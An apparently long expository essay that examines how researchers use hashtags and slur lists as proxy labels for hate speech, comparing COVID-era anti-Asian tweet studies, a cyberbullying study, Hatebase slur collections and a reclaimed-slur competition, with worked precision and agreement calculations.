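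Three of the eight topics were more common in the "Chinese virus" tweets. The researchers called one of them "Lie and Racism" because its leading words included "lie" and "racist". Another was about the Chinese government and the outbreak. They concluded that the findings contradict public figures who said the name referred only to where the virus came from. The difference in topics is good evidence that people used the name differently from "COVID-19", but people mostly use the word "racist" to accuse others. If somebody tweets that saying "Chinese virus" is racist, a topic model groups that tweet with the ones the person is objecting to. The researchers also hid the names and trained classifiers to guess from the rest of each tweet which kind of name it had contained. The classifiers easily told the two kinds apart, but they would also do so if many of the "Chinese virus" tweets were arguments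 about the name.

The same word also misled Pei and Mehta (2020). Their paper, *#Coronavirus or #Chinesevirus?!*, called #chinesevirus and #chinavirus "racist hashtags" from the outset and tracked negative feeling in 69,470 tweets with one or both. A dictionary-based sentiment program scored about half of the tweets as negative in each of three periods from late January to the end of March, and a third as positive in the last period. The frequent words in January's negative tweets included "outbreak", "death" and "toll", which are hard to avoid in any tweet about an epidemic. In the second half of March, "racist" entered the ten most frequent words. Pei and Mehta took this, together with a popular hashtag accusing China of lying, as a sign that more users were openly spreading racial discrimination and blame. But at least some of the users who wrote "racist" must have been complaining about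 racism.

Their list of racist hashtags included #sinophobia, which is the name of the prejudice. For a later study, *Beyond a binary of (non)racist tweets*, Pei and Mehta (2021) had research assistants read 6,000 tweets containing at least one of 18 hashtags of this kind. The assistants labelled 1,329 of the tweets not racist.

### Twelve terms as indicators of prejudice

Wheeler, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *#WashTheHate*, made the assumption on a much larger scale. They used 12 hashtags and keywords "as indicators of anti-Asian prejudice" and counted 4,521,457 tweets containing at least one of them between January 2020 and April 2021. The list ranges from ethnic slurs to #makechinapay and #ccpvirus (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). Adding these together assumes that they are all equally good signs of prejudice.

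The most common of the 12 terms in the United States was #ccpvirus. Wheeler and colleagues note its political connotation and suggest that it came from reports that the Chinese Communist Party had withheld information about the virus. That is a good reason to doubt that the hashtag indicates prejudice against Asians, but they still include its tweets in the total. India produced nearly as many tweets with the 12 terms as the United States did, 228,621 against 233,705. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their countries' border in June 2020, so some of the Indian tweets may have been about China as a military rival.

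A human annotator checked a random sample of the locations that the researchers' program had assigned to users and found that 99.8 per cent of the American ones were correct. The researchers report no similar check of whether the tweets were prejudiced, which was harder to judge and was the subject of the study. They also ranked American states by their use of the terms, with Tennessee first at about three times the average. This ranking depends on people in different states using the terms with the same intent. That is a large assumption, because the precision of #StopIslam differed widely between American and British users. The study's five positive hashtags, such as #stopasianhate, have the opposite weakness, since people can quote them to mock them.

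Later readers tend to overlook how the researchers chose the tweets. *Anti-Asian sentiment on social media and mental health*, a 2025 systematic review, describes a study of the same 13 million tweets as an investigation of "anti-Asian hate and counter-hate messages", treating a list of search terms as a finding about hate.

Counting the name itself makes sense only when the question is how far it spread. Budhwani and Sun (2020), in *Creating COVID-19 Stigma by Referencing the Novel Coronavirus as the "Chinese virus"*, compared how often Americans tweeted variants of the phrase in the weeks before and after Trump's tweet. They were concerned that calling the virus Chinese could create stigma, meaning that it could lower a group's standing in other people's eyes. If the phrase does this whenever people see it, every use should be counted, whatever the reason for typing it, because even a complaint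 about the phrase adds to the exposure. Showing that the spread harmed anyone would require evidence about the people who saw the phrase or the people it described.

### #MAGA in a study of bullies

In September 2019 a study of abuse on Twitter drew criticism for its treatment of "MAGA", short for Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again". In *Twitter Study Targets 'MAGA' As 'Cyberbullying' But 'Pro Choice' As 'Normal'*, an article on the conservative site NewsBusters, Weaver (2019) said that the researchers had called "MAGA" an aggressive term and sorted users by the topics they discussed. Weaver warned that their program could remove people from Twitter for using the word. The worry had some basis, because the researchers had told the BBC that the tool could help find and delete abusive accounts (Binghamton University, *New algorithms aim to stamp abuse on Twitter*, 2019).

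In *Detecting Cyberbullying and Cyberaggression in Social Media* (Chatzakou, Leontiadis and colleagues, 2019), people labelled the users first, and the researchers only then looked at what each group talked about.

They began with #GamerGate, the hashtag of a campaign that presented itself as a dispute about ethics in video game journalism and became notorious for threats of rape and murder against women. From June to August 2016, they collected 600,000 tweets with #GamerGate or with hashtags that appeared alongside it, a list that grew automatically to 308. They also collected a million random tweets for comparison. They call #GamerGate a "relatively unambiguous" hashtag for finding abuse, but note that people on both sides of the controversy used it and that not all the activity in the collection is aggressive or bullying. Their other examples of good starting hashtags include #BlackLivesMatter.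 That is a reasonable place to search, since abusive people turn up wherever others discuss racism, but it would be absurd to label tweets as abusive because they contain the hashtag.

The researchers then grouped each user's tweets into batches of five to ten, and five paid workers judged each batch, labelling the user a bully, an aggressor, a spammer or normal. An aggressor had posted at least one negative tweet with intent to harm or insult, and a bully had done so repeatedly on one topic, against people who might not easily defend themselves. At least three workers agreed on 1,303 of the 1,500 batches, but kappa was only 0.54. On test batches that the researchers had labelled themselves, the workers recognised 54 per cent of the bullying and 61 per cent of the aggression. The workers' labels yielded 58 bullies and 43 aggressors.

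Finally, a topic model produced three lists of frequent words for each kind of user. "Maga" is one of ten words in one of the aggressors' lists, along with "brexit", "like", "more" and "medical". The five top hashtags that the paper gives for aggressors do not include #maga, but they do include #brexit, which is also in the top five for normal users. One of the bullies' lists contains "feelthebern", a slogan of Bernie Sanders's supporters, so anyone who считает Trump's slogan abusive because it appears in such a list would have to say the same of Sanders's.

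A word can be common among abusive users even if most people who use it are not abusive. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 users are abusive, about the share in the study, and that 30 per cent of them use a certain slogan, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Then 24 abusive users and 92 others use it. The slogan is three times as common among abusive users, but 79 per cent of the people who use it are not abusive. The paper gives no such figures for "maga". It also labels people, not tweets, and one insulting tweet was enough to make someone an aggressor. The tweets in which these users wrote "maga" may therefore have been civil.

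The same arithmetic applies to #GamerGate. About 95 per cent of the bullies and aggressors came from the Gamergate collection. The researchers took equal numbers of batches from the two collections, so roughly 15 per cent of the labelled Gamergate users were abusive, compared with under 1 per cent of the others. The hashtag was excellent for finding abuse, but using it as the label would have misclassified roughly 85 per cent of the Gamergate users.

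Weaver's article leaves out a better objection. The classifier's inputs include how many hashtags a user types but not which ones, so it has no rule against #MAGA. But nearly all the abusive users in its training data came from one political quarrel in one summer. Along with the signs of abuse, it could have learned some of that crowd's habits, such as using a lot of hashtags. People who argue about politics in the same style without abusing anyone would then be the most likely to be mislabeled.

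## Anti-Chinese hashtags checked against the tweets themselves

Hswen's team coded the hashtags that appeared beside #chinesevirus but did not measure how many of the tweets were hostile. Two other teams had people read the tweets. In *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media*, Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues (2020) presented 20,000 hand-labeled tweets. They wanted to train a classifier, but they also counted how many tweets with each hashtag were hostile.

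The researchers began with 14 hashtags that linked the virus to East Asia, such as #wuhan and #chinaflu, and collected 159,320 unique English-language tweets posted between January and 17 March 2020. Three annotators rated the attitude to East Asia in each of the 1,000 most common hashtags, and 97 hashtags received a negative rating from at least one annotator. The researchers then drew 10,000 tweets at random from the whole pool and another 10,000 from the tweets with any of the 97 hashtags, so that the classifier would have enough hostile examples to learn from.

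### Hiding the hashtags from the annotators

In a trial round, annotators saw the hashtags and labelled nearly every tweet with a hostile hashtag as prejudiced, even when the rest of the tweet was neutral. The team had chosen half of the tweets by those same hashtags, so a classifier trained on such labels would mostly have learned a list of hashtags and would have done badly on hostile tweets without them.

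Deleting the hashtags would have caused a different problem. Twitter users often put them in the middle of a sentence in place of ordinary words, and "#china lied about #covid19" makes little sense without them. So the team hid each hashtag's attitude and kept its topic. One annotator matched the 1,000 common hashtags to five placeholders:

| Placeholder | Topic of the original hashtag | Examples |
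|---|---|---|
| #EASTASIA | East Asia only | #china, #wuhan |
| #VIRUS | The virus only | #coronavirus, #covid19 |
| #EASTASIAVIRUS | East Asia and the virus | #wuhanflu, #chinavirus |
| #OTHERCOUNTRYVIRUS | Another country and the virus | #italycovid |
| #HASHTAG | Anything else | #maga, #spain |

All rarer hashtags became #HASHTAG. Under these rules, #fuckchina gets the same placeholder as #china. If somebody tweeted "Nine days indoors thanks to #fuckchina and its #wuhanflu", the annotators would have to judge it from "Nine days indoors thanks to #EASTASIA and its #EASTASIAVIRUS". The classifier received the same masked text, so anyone who applies it to new tweets has to mask those too.

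The 26 annotators had all trained for at least four weeks on an earlier hate speech project. Two of them labelled each tweet independently, and one of two experts settled any disagreement. In the final labels, 3,898 tweets (19.5 per cent) were hostile to East Asia, 1,433 (7.2 per cent) were critical of it, 116 (0.6 per cent) were counterspeech, 1,029 (5.1 per cent) discussed anti-Asian prejudice without expressing or opposing it, and 13,528 (67.6 per cent) fit none of these categories.

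Opponents of the hashtags were rare here, unlike under #StopIslam, where they posted most of the harmless tweets. Most of the tweets that a hashtag label would get wrong were about other subjects. Because half of the sample came from tweets with hostile hashtags, the 19.5 per cent is not an estimate of hostility on Twitter, or even in the pool.

### From 19.5 to 67.5 per cent

The annotators had not seen the hashtags, so the hashtags could not have influenced their labels and the team could compare the two fairly. The counts below come from an earlier version of the paper by Vidgen and colleagues, and the intervals are calculated from those counts.

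| Hashtag | Tweets | Hostile | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #fuckchina | 80 | 54 | 67.5% | 57–77% |
| #blamechina | 38 | 23 | 60.5% | 45–74% |
| #huawei | 30 | 16 | 53.3% | 36–70% |
| #boycottchina | 350 | 185 | 52.9% | 48–58% |
| #china_is_terrorist | 345 | 168 | 48.7% | 43–54% |
| #ccp | 850 | 395 | 46.5% | 43–50% |

#fuckchina is strong evidence of hostility. In the whole sample the odds that a tweet was hostile were 0.195 / 0.805, or about one to four. Among tweets with #fuckchina they were 0.675 / 0.325, or about two to one, which is nearly nine times as high. A moderator with time to read only a few tweets would do well to start with these. As a label, though, the hashtag would still be wrong for 26 of the 80 tweets. Labelling every #ccp tweet hostile would be wrong more often than right.

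Eighty tweets are also too few to fix the precision closely. The intervals in the table use Wilson's formula, in which p is the share observed, n the number of tweets and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

limits = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.675 and n = 80, the confidence limits are 0.57 and 0.77. In another sample of the same size, #fuckchina could easily have scored the same as #blamechina or #boycottchina. The formula accounts only for chance in which tweets were sampled, so any labeling mistakes add to the uncertainty.

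Luck matters even more when a hashtag is chosen for its high share of hostile tweets. Vidgen and colleagues listed the 20 hashtags with the highest shares among those with at least ten hostile tweets. The top three, #rule1, #rule2 and #rule3, had shares of 85 to 87 per cent and 20 to 26 uses each. None of these hashtags is hostile in itself. The tweets may be adaptations of the same joke or message, in which case they are hardly independent evidence.

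It is also surprising that #huawei, the name of a Chinese technology company, had slightly higher precision than #china_is_terrorist, although with only 30 tweets the difference could be chance. The sampling may also have raised #huawei's precision. If #huawei was not one of the 97 hostile hashtags, tweets with it were more likely to be sampled when they also had one of the 97. #fuckchina was almost certainly one of the 97, and all tweets with a listed hashtag had the same chance of selection, so its precision was not raised in this way. But every tweet in the pool also had one of the 14 original hashtags, so the 67.5 per cent for #fuckchina applies to tweets about the virus or Wuhan and might not hold for tweets about trade.

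Recall was low for all of these hashtags. #fuckchina appeared in 54 of the 3,898 hostile tweets in the sample, or 1.4 per cent. The 20 listed hashtags together appeared in at most 1,135 of them, or 29 per cent, and in fewer if some tweets had several. The team deliberately oversampled tweets with hostile hashtags, so #fuckchina would have appeared in an even smaller share of the hostile tweets in the full pool.

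### Hostility that only the hashtag expresses

Masking hashtags can hide abuse, because some people put all their hostility into the hashtag. In the *Annotation Codebook for East Asian Prejudice*, Vidgen, Hall and Guest (2020) told annotators never to assume that a tweet was abusive because of its hashtag. Their example is "Eat Wise" followed by a placeholder for East Asia and the virus. With the placeholder, the tweet is harmless advice. If the original hashtag mocked Chinese food, the tweet was a sneer that the dataset would not record.

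The codebook counts calls for a boycott as hostility. "Check the label before you buy shoes. #boycottchina" is such a call, but with the hashtag masked, an annotator would have seen only shopping advice and a placeholder. The figure of 52.9 per cent for #boycottchina is therefore probably too low by the team's own rules. In one of the codebook's examples of incitement, the threat is in a hashtag calling for a nuclear attack on China. Masking it would leave only a placeholder and the words "Before it's too late".

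Annotators also needed some sign in the text that a tweet was about East Asia. Without one, the tweet automatically went into the non-related category, like the team's example "Love being out in the sun" with placeholders for the virus and East Asia. "Worst spring of my life. #fuckchina" would presumably have gone into the same category, although many people would call it hostile.

Masking can occasionally cause the opposite mistake, making a tweet that objects to hostility look hostile. "Whoever started #fuckchina is a disgrace" defends China, or at least objects to abusing it, but after masking it reads "Whoever started #EASTASIA is a disgrace", which looks like an attack. But opposition was so rare in this sample that the missed hostility probably matters more, so the shares in the table are more likely to be too low than too high.

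In the trial round, seeing the hashtags led annotators to label nearly all such tweets as prejudiced. The true share for #fuckchina is probably between 67.5 per cent and nearly 100 per cent. The team could have narrowed this range by having annotators label a few hundred tweets with the hashtags masked, then again with them restored. The hashtag would have been the reason for any change in label, and an expert could have checked whether the change was justified. Masked labels are still a sensible choice for training a classifier to recognise hostile language, because they make the classifier learn from the rest of the tweet.

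### Criticism or hostility

The hostility category is wider than the United Nations definition of hate speech because it includes abuse of governments, parties and companies. Vidgen and colleagues separated hostility from criticism mainly by how a tweet attacked its target, although they noted that attacks on states tended to be criticism and attacks on people hostility.

For example, saying that the Chinese government hid information about the virus counts as criticism, but saying that it was "just like" the government to hide it counts as hostility, because it treats dishonesty as part of the government's character. Demanding compensation from the Chinese state is criticism, but demanding it from the Chinese people is hostility. "China virus" is not hostile in itself, unlike names for the disease that mock Chinese culture or imply that somebody released it on purpose. A conspiracy theory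 counts as hostility even if it targets a government.

The codebook also counts calls for sanctions as hostility, because it treats them as support for financial harm. The tweet that demanded sanctions on Valdia for jailing a newspaper editor would therefore be hostile under this codebook, though it is not hate speech under the United Nations definition. Such rules can work if annotators apply them consistently, but many readers who see "19.5 per cent hostile" will not guess that the figure includes calls for sanctions.

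Annotators found the boundary hard to apply. They chose the same category for 78 per cent of tweets, but much of that agreement was on plainly unrelated tweets. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which can handle more than two annotators, and averaged it over the pairs. The average was 0.64 for non-related tweets, 0.53 for hostility and only 0.27 for criticism. For criticism, the worst pair scored 0.14, little better than chance.

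The experts had to settle the category of 4,478 tweets. For 347 of them, they picked a category that neither annotator had chosen, most often criticism where one annotator had chosen hostility and the other non-related. Many people evidently agree that a tweet is negative but disagree about how negative it must be to count as hostile. If the team had counted all criticism as hostility, the hostile share would have risen from 19.5 to 26.7 per cent.

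More recent projects have the same difficulty. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.50 for classifying tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and 0.42 for its English sample of 45,000 tweets.

The classifier also had trouble separating hostility from criticism. Its F1 score, averaged over four categories, was 0.83 after the researchers merged counterspeech with discussion of prejudice. When they examined 340 of its errors, the largest group, at 29 per cent, came from confusing hostility and criticism. In 58 of the 340 cases, they decided that the classifier was right and the label was wrong.

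### Hashtags against text in COVID-HATE

The second dataset, COVID-HATE, comes from *Racism is a Virus* (He, Ziems and colleagues, 2021). It contains 206 million English-language tweets from January 2020 to March 2021, collected using 42 keywords and hashtags. These included neutral names for the disease, anti-Asian terms, and slogans against racism such as #RacismIsAVirus.

The researchers decided against using the hashtags as labels because people add them to make their tweets more visible, and because a tweet can be hateful without a hateful hashtag. One of their neutral examples is a news item about the White House asking Congress for $2.5 billion to fight the virus, which ends with several hashtags, including #wuhanvirus. They also quote an angry tweet that calls the name "Chinese virus" racist, and note that a keyword search could wrongly flag the tweet as hateful because of its swearing.

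They trained two undergraduates, one of Chinese and one of Indian descent, to label tweets as hateful toward Asians, counterspeech or neutral. Their definition of hate, like that of Vidgen and colleagues, included abuse of countries and organisations and depended on whether a tweet treated the Chinese as a distinct and inferior kind of people. The students agreed on 68 per cent of tweets, with a kappa of 0.448 for hate and 0.590 for counterspeech. The team removed the tweets the students disagreed on, along with 110 that attacked other groups, which left 429 hateful tweets, 517 of counterspeech and 1,344 neutral ones. The paper doesn't mention masking the hashtags, so the students may have relied on them, as the annotators did in the trial round of the other project.

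The researchers then compared three kinds of input for a classifier. The first was a count of each of the 42 hashtags and keywords in a tweet. The second was a set of 90 linguistic measurements, covering such things as style and emotional vocabulary. The third was the output of BERT, a language model that represents each word in the light of the words around it. They tested each version on tweets that it had not seen in training. The scores for detecting hate were:

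| Input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtags and keywords | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Linguistic measurements | 0.541 | 0.233 | 0.323 |
| BERT | 0.765 | 0.760 | 0.762 |

The hashtag version must have labelled nearly every tweet neutral, which may explain its F1 of 0.005 better than the hashtags being worthless. It found 99.9 per cent of the neutral tweets, and 59.1 per cent of the tweets it labelled neutral really were, almost exactly the share of neutral tweets in the data. The published scores suggest that it labelled about 2,270 of the 2,290 tweets neutral and perhaps two hateful, one of them correctly. The researchers attributed the low F1 to hashtags that "convey low semantic meaning".

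A program that ignored the tweets and called every one of them hateful would have done far better. Its precision would be 429 / 2,290 = 0.187 and its recall 1, so:

F1 = 2 × 0.187 × 1 / (0.187 + 1) ≈ 0.32

That is about the same as the score for the 90 linguistic measurements. A method can score 0.005 on these data only if it classifies almost no tweets as hateful, which may happen even if its input is informative.

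For example, suppose that 100 tweets have a hashtag, and that 45 of them are neutral, 35 hateful and 20 counterspeech. Another 100 tweets don't have it, and 95 of those are neutral and five hateful. Hate is seven times as likely in tweets with the hashtag. But "neutral" is still the most likely category for every tweet, so a classifier that always picks the most likely category never labels a tweet "hateful", and its F1 for hate is 0. A classifier that used the same information but labelled every tweet with the hashtag "hateful" would have a precision of 35 per cent, a recall of 35 / 40 = 87.5 per cent and an F1 of 0.50.

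The training method may have made the classifiers' results worse. All three versions went through the training data three times, with very small adjustments at each step. This is common for BERT, which has already learned a great deal from other text and needs only light tuning. A network that starts with random weights and has to learn from 42 counts may barely improve with so little training.

BERT probably saw the hashtags as well, since they are part of the tweet and the researchers do not mention removing them. Combining all three kinds of input gave roughly the same performance as BERT alone, as one would expect if BERT had already used the information in the hashtags. The comparison is good evidence that reading the whole tweet works much better than counting 42 terms. The 0.005 does not show how much a better-tuned classifier could learn from the terms, and the figures for #fuckchina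 suggest that some of them would help considerably.

### Leaving out the tweets people disagreed about

BERT's score of 0.762 came only from tweets that both students had labelled the same way, which tend to be easy ones, such as an insult aimed at all Chinese people. The test left out tweets that divided the students, such as a sarcastic remark about Beijing, and a classifier is likely to fail on those.

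In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) measured this effect on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three workers. They trained a BERT classifier on the majority labels. It correctly classified 80.1 per cent of the posts with unanimous labels, 57.9 per cent of the disputed ones and 69.1 per cent overall. Dropping the disputed posts from the test would therefore have raised its measured accuracy by 11 percentage points without improving the classifier.

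The same can be tried roughly for COVID-HATE. From the published recall figures, BERT was right about 85 per cent of the tweets on which the students agreed. If it had been right about 58 per cent of the rest, as in HateXplain, its overall accuracy would have been:

0.68 × 85 + 0.32 × 58 ≈ 76 per cent

The two datasets have different categories, so this is only an illustration. It is also unclear what the "right" label is for a disputed tweet. HateXplain can use a two-to-one majority. Two annotators who disagree have no majority, so He and colleagues had to find a third opinion or discard the tweet. Vidgen and colleagues used experts, which kept the difficult tweets in their test. Of the 135 hate speech datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 48 used a simple majority, 27 brought in additional annotators and eight settled disagreements in meetings.

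Some disputed labels are certainly careless, but others reflect real disagreement, which weakens the argument that a test is better off without them. In HateXplain, the workers also marked the words that had decided their labels, and Muhumuza and colleagues found that workers who split between "hateful" and "offensive" had often marked the same words. They had read the post in the same way but disagreed about how bad it was, much like the annotators who divided over criticism and hostility.

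Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, found other causes. They collected five judgements on each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the American election and Black Lives Matter, and discarded the work of annotators who failed checks on clear cases. The remaining annotators were still unanimous on only 43 per cent of the tweets. The researchers read the tweets that had split annotators three to two and found that many were rhetorical questions, expressions of anger without a clear target, or remarks that depended on an earlier tweet. They argue that tests should include more of these ambiguous tweets.

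Dropping ambiguous tweets from the training data is easier to defend than dropping them from the test data. Leonardelli and colleagues trained one classifier on 900 tweets with unanimous labels and another on 900 with three-to-two labels. The first scored 0.746 and the second 0.639. Training on the unanimous tweets plus the less certain ones, 2,700 in all, gave 0.745, about the same as the unanimous tweets alone. A team could reasonably train on only the clear tweets as long as it also tested on ambiguous ones. COVID-HATE's classifier went on to label all 206 million tweets, including the ambiguous ones.

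### Why three studies found about 20 per cent

In *Exploring U.S. Shifts in Anti-Asian Sentiment with the Emergence of COVID-19*, Nguyen, Criss and colleagues (2020) read and coded 3,300 American tweets that contained both a term for an ethnic group and a term for the pandemic. In *Not All Asians are the Same*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2024) searched for neutral words such as "Chinese" and "Korean", then read and labelled about 10,300 tweets from August 2019 to July 2020.

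| Study | How the team selected the tweets | Hostile | Opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues | 14 hashtags, then half by hostile hashtag | 19.5% | 0.6% |
| He and colleagues | Pandemic terms, with extra hostile and anti-racist ones; agreed labels only | 18.7% | 22.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | An ethnic term and a pandemic term | 20% | 20% |
| Wu and colleagues | Names of Asian groups, spread evenly over toxicity scores | 34% | Not counted |

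It is mostly a coincidence that the first three studies all found about a fifth of the tweets hostile. The share of opposing tweets ranges from 0.6 to 22.6 per cent, so the teams were probably measuring different things. He and colleagues searched for anti-racist slogans, while Vidgen and colleagues stopped collecting on 17 March, the day after Trump's "Chinese Virus" tweet, and so missed most of the argument about it. Vidgen and colleagues also counted a tweet as hostile if it contained both hostility and opposition to hostility, such as one that defended Chinese scientists but attacked "their lying government".

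The hostile categories also differ. Nguyen and colleagues group racism with blame, and one of their examples of blame is a tweet that holds Trump responsible for the crisis, so their 20 per cent is not a share of anti-Asian tweets. The phrase "Chinese virus" appears in both their hostile and non-hostile examples, first in a tweet sarcastically thanking China for it and then in one telling people not to call it that.

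Wu and colleagues got the 34 per cent figure by sorting each week's tweets into ten bands by an automatic toxicity score, then reading and labelling 20 from each band. Very toxic tweets are rare on Twitter but made up as much of this sample as mild ones. A classifier trained on these labels marked 383,546 tweets in the full collection of about 2.6 million as anti-Asian, or roughly 15 per cent.

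## Slur lists: from a few per cent hateful to nearly all

Slurs, words that insult people for belonging to a group, can be unreliable proxy labels for hate speech, as can hashtags like #chinesevirus. Two research teams collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, an online database of words and phrases that internet users have reported as hate speech. Annotators called about 5 per cent of one team's tweets hate speech, and more than 95 per cent of the other's.

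Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, searched Twitter for Hatebase terms and downloaded the timelines of the 33,458 users they found. The timelines held 85.4 million tweets, from which they drew a random sample of about 25,000 containing a Hatebase term. At least three paid workers read each tweet and called it hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. By majority vote, 5 per cent were hate speech, 76 per cent were offensive and 16.6 per cent were neither. The workers unanimously called only 1.3 per cent hate speech.

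*Hate Lingo* began with 740 English terms from Hatebase, but aimed for a collection that was almost entirely hate speech. The collection was divided into attacks on individuals and attacks on whole groups. Annotators judged 97.8 per cent of a sample of the attacks on individuals to be hate speech, and 95.6 per cent of a sample of the attacks on groups.

The 95.6 per cent for attacks on groups is weak evidence about word lists, because only 331 of the 2,543 attacks were new. The rest came from earlier datasets that people had already labelled, including Davidson's, so the annotators were mostly confirming other people's judgements. The 97.8 per cent for attacks on individuals is a better comparison with Davidson's 5 per cent, because nearly all of those attacks came from the search for Hatebase terms.

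### From 5 to 97.8 per cent

Part of the gap comes from the choice of terms. Davidson and colleagues' list contained "charlie" and "bird", which hardly anyone uses as insults. For *Hate Lingo*, experts went through the terms five times and removed ambiguous ones such as "pancake". A random sample of matching tweets also gives the most common words the most weight, so everyday swearing can outnumber rarer words that nearly always express hatred.

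The remaining terms still matched tweets from people condemning slurs, so the team ran the tweets through Google's Perspective API and kept those that scored at least 0.8 for toxicity and at least 0.5 for attacking another commenter. They also required each tweet to mention another account and to contain "you" or a similar word. A tweet that passes all these tests is very likely to be abuse. The filters left 28,318 tweets from a one per cent sample of all public tweets posted between January 2016 and July 2017.

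The two studies also gave annotators different options. Davidson's workers could call a tweet offensive, and did so three times out of four. The *Hate Lingo* annotators had to choose between hate speech and not hate speech. This difference matters most for sexist insults, because Davidson and colleagues found that people tended to label them as offensive but racist and homophobic words as hateful. Gender accounts for 47 per cent of the tweets that the *Hate Lingo* team found with its terms, and Davidson's workers would probably have called many of those offensive rather than hateful.

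The annotators' instructions may also have widened the gap. Davidson's workers read that a word, however offensive, did not necessarily make a tweet hate speech. The *Hate Lingo* annotators received a definition based on the rules of Facebook and Twitter, and examples of hateful tweets from each of eight categories. Someone who has just read hateful tweets containing slurs may well take the next slur as a sign of hate.

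Neither team measured how much each of these differences contributed. But when the *Hate Lingo* team removed everything from Davidson's dataset that did not fit their own definition, they kept 1,327 tweets, again about 5 per cent. That suggests that the selection of tweets mattered more than the definition, unless the team simply followed Davidson's labels.

### What the filters throw away

Strict filters raise precision by discarding posts, some of which are hateful. Suppose there are 1,000 hateful posts, half of which contain a word on the list.

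| Posts kept | Total | Hateful | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with a listed word | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 50% |
| After dropping ambiguous words | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 40% |
| After requiring a high toxicity score | 450 | 270 | 60% | 27% |
| After requiring "you" and another account | 100 | 97 | 97% | 9.7% |

The final collection is almost pure, but nine in ten hateful posts are missing from it.

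*Hate Lingo* does not estimate recall, but its rules show what it would miss. Davidson and colleagues quote a tweet declaring that nobody but Anglo-Saxon Protestants has a right to be alive in the United States. The tweet contains no slur for a particular group and addresses nobody, so the rules would exclude it. Hatred of a religious group can also be expressed without a slur, since people who hate Muslims can just write "Muslims". The *Hate Lingo* search found only 48 tweets attacking people for their religion, while a single earlier dataset supplied 1,651.

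The filters can also shape what researchers conclude about hate speech. *Hate Lingo* reported that attacks on individuals were more personal and angrier than attacks on groups. But the study had selected nearly all the attacks on individuals for containing "you" and scoring high on toxicity, which partly explains the result.

Hashtags worked less well for the team than slurs. They picked 13 hashtags that seemed likely to lead to hate speech and kept the four with the most hateful use, which gave them 887 tweets. Two-thirds of these tweets (597) had #istandwithhatespeech, which turned out to mark discussion of hate speech, so they were not hateful.

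Davidson and colleagues advise anyone who must use a word list to choose a short, precise one over a longer one that catches more. This is good advice for finding clear examples of hate speech, but it is less helpful for counting hate speech, because a short list can miss most of it.

### Who is using the word, and how

Some of the harmless tweets in Davidson's sample are quotations, such as lines from rap songs. Others repeat a slur to object to it. One tweet called for a boycott of an American football team whose name was a slur for Native Americans, and the workers labelled it hate speech. Davidson and colleagues think the workers skimmed it and picked out the offensive word, so reading by hand doesn't always prevent the mistakes that come from using a word list.

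Dialect is harder for an outsider to judge. Some African Americans use a variant of a well-known slur in ordinary conversation, often about friends. In *Qualitative analysis* (2026), a small student project, two AI models marked a crude complaint about taking out braids as offensive. The human readers guessed, perhaps correctly, from the hairstyle that the author was Black and making a self-deprecating joke, and they called the post normal.

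How often slurs are used in a non-derogatory way depends on the list. The think tank Demos collected about 127,000 tweets containing racial slurs over nine days in 2012, and as many as 70 per cent used them in a non-derogatory way, according to Time's *10,000 Racial Slurs Are Tweeted Each Day*. HuffPost UK's *Sensitive Content* reports that a single phrase for a young white man appeared in 49 per cent of the tweets, so the non-derogatory share could have been quite different without it.

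Classifiers can inherit the problem. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020) note in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage* that classifiers trained on posts found by keyword tend to be highly sensitive to slurs. Davidson's classifier had an overall F1 of 0.90, helped by the large number of offensive tweets. For hate speech alone, its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, for an F1 of about 0.51.

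### Detecting reclaimed slurs

People reclaim a slur against their own group when they use it to express pride or solidarity. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect this in posts about LGBTQ+ people. The organisers searched existing collections of Twitter and Reddit posts for listed terms, then narrowed the results with words such as "pride" and "rainbow". Five native speakers judged whether the writer of each post was reclaiming the term. The organisers tried to balance these annotators by gender and by whether they were LGBTQ+. Nineteen teams entered classifiers.

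| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Reclaimed, by majority vote | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best F1, from the post alone | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Best F1, with the author's biography | 0.90 | 0.74 | No biographies |

Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa and, as with kappa, 0 means agreement no better than chance. The F1 scores are averages of the scores for reclaimed uses and other uses.

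The Italian posts were easier partly because a classifier could get many of them right by learning which label goes with which word. In the test posts, every use of an altered spelling of one slur was reclaimed, while "trans", an ordinary word also on the list, was reclaimed in only 5 of 456 cases.

In English, a program that always answered "not reclaimed" would be right 91 per cent of the time and have an average F1 of 0.48, so the winning entry's 0.64 is a modest improvement. That entry used Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, with a database of reclaimed terms. Stronger models might do better, but labels on which people barely agree are a poor test of that. One of the English posts is wrongly labelled as reclaimed. Its author is friendly to transgender people but uses a slur for them only as a short word for a car's transmission.

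A post can contain a slur without reclaiming it or being hateful. In one of the Spanish examples, a man complains that people in a passing Pride caravan shouted at him that he was gay too, and he repeats the slur they used. The share of reclaimed posts therefore cannot be used to calculate the precision of the slurs. It also does not apply to slurs in general, because the search for words like "pride" favoured posts that were likely to reclaim them.

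Since reclaiming a word depends on who is speaking, the organisers expected the authors' biographies to help. More than half of the systems submitted both with and without biographies did worse with them, and the largest gain was about 0.03. Some teams blamed uninformative biographies, such as "Music lover" or "Madrid".

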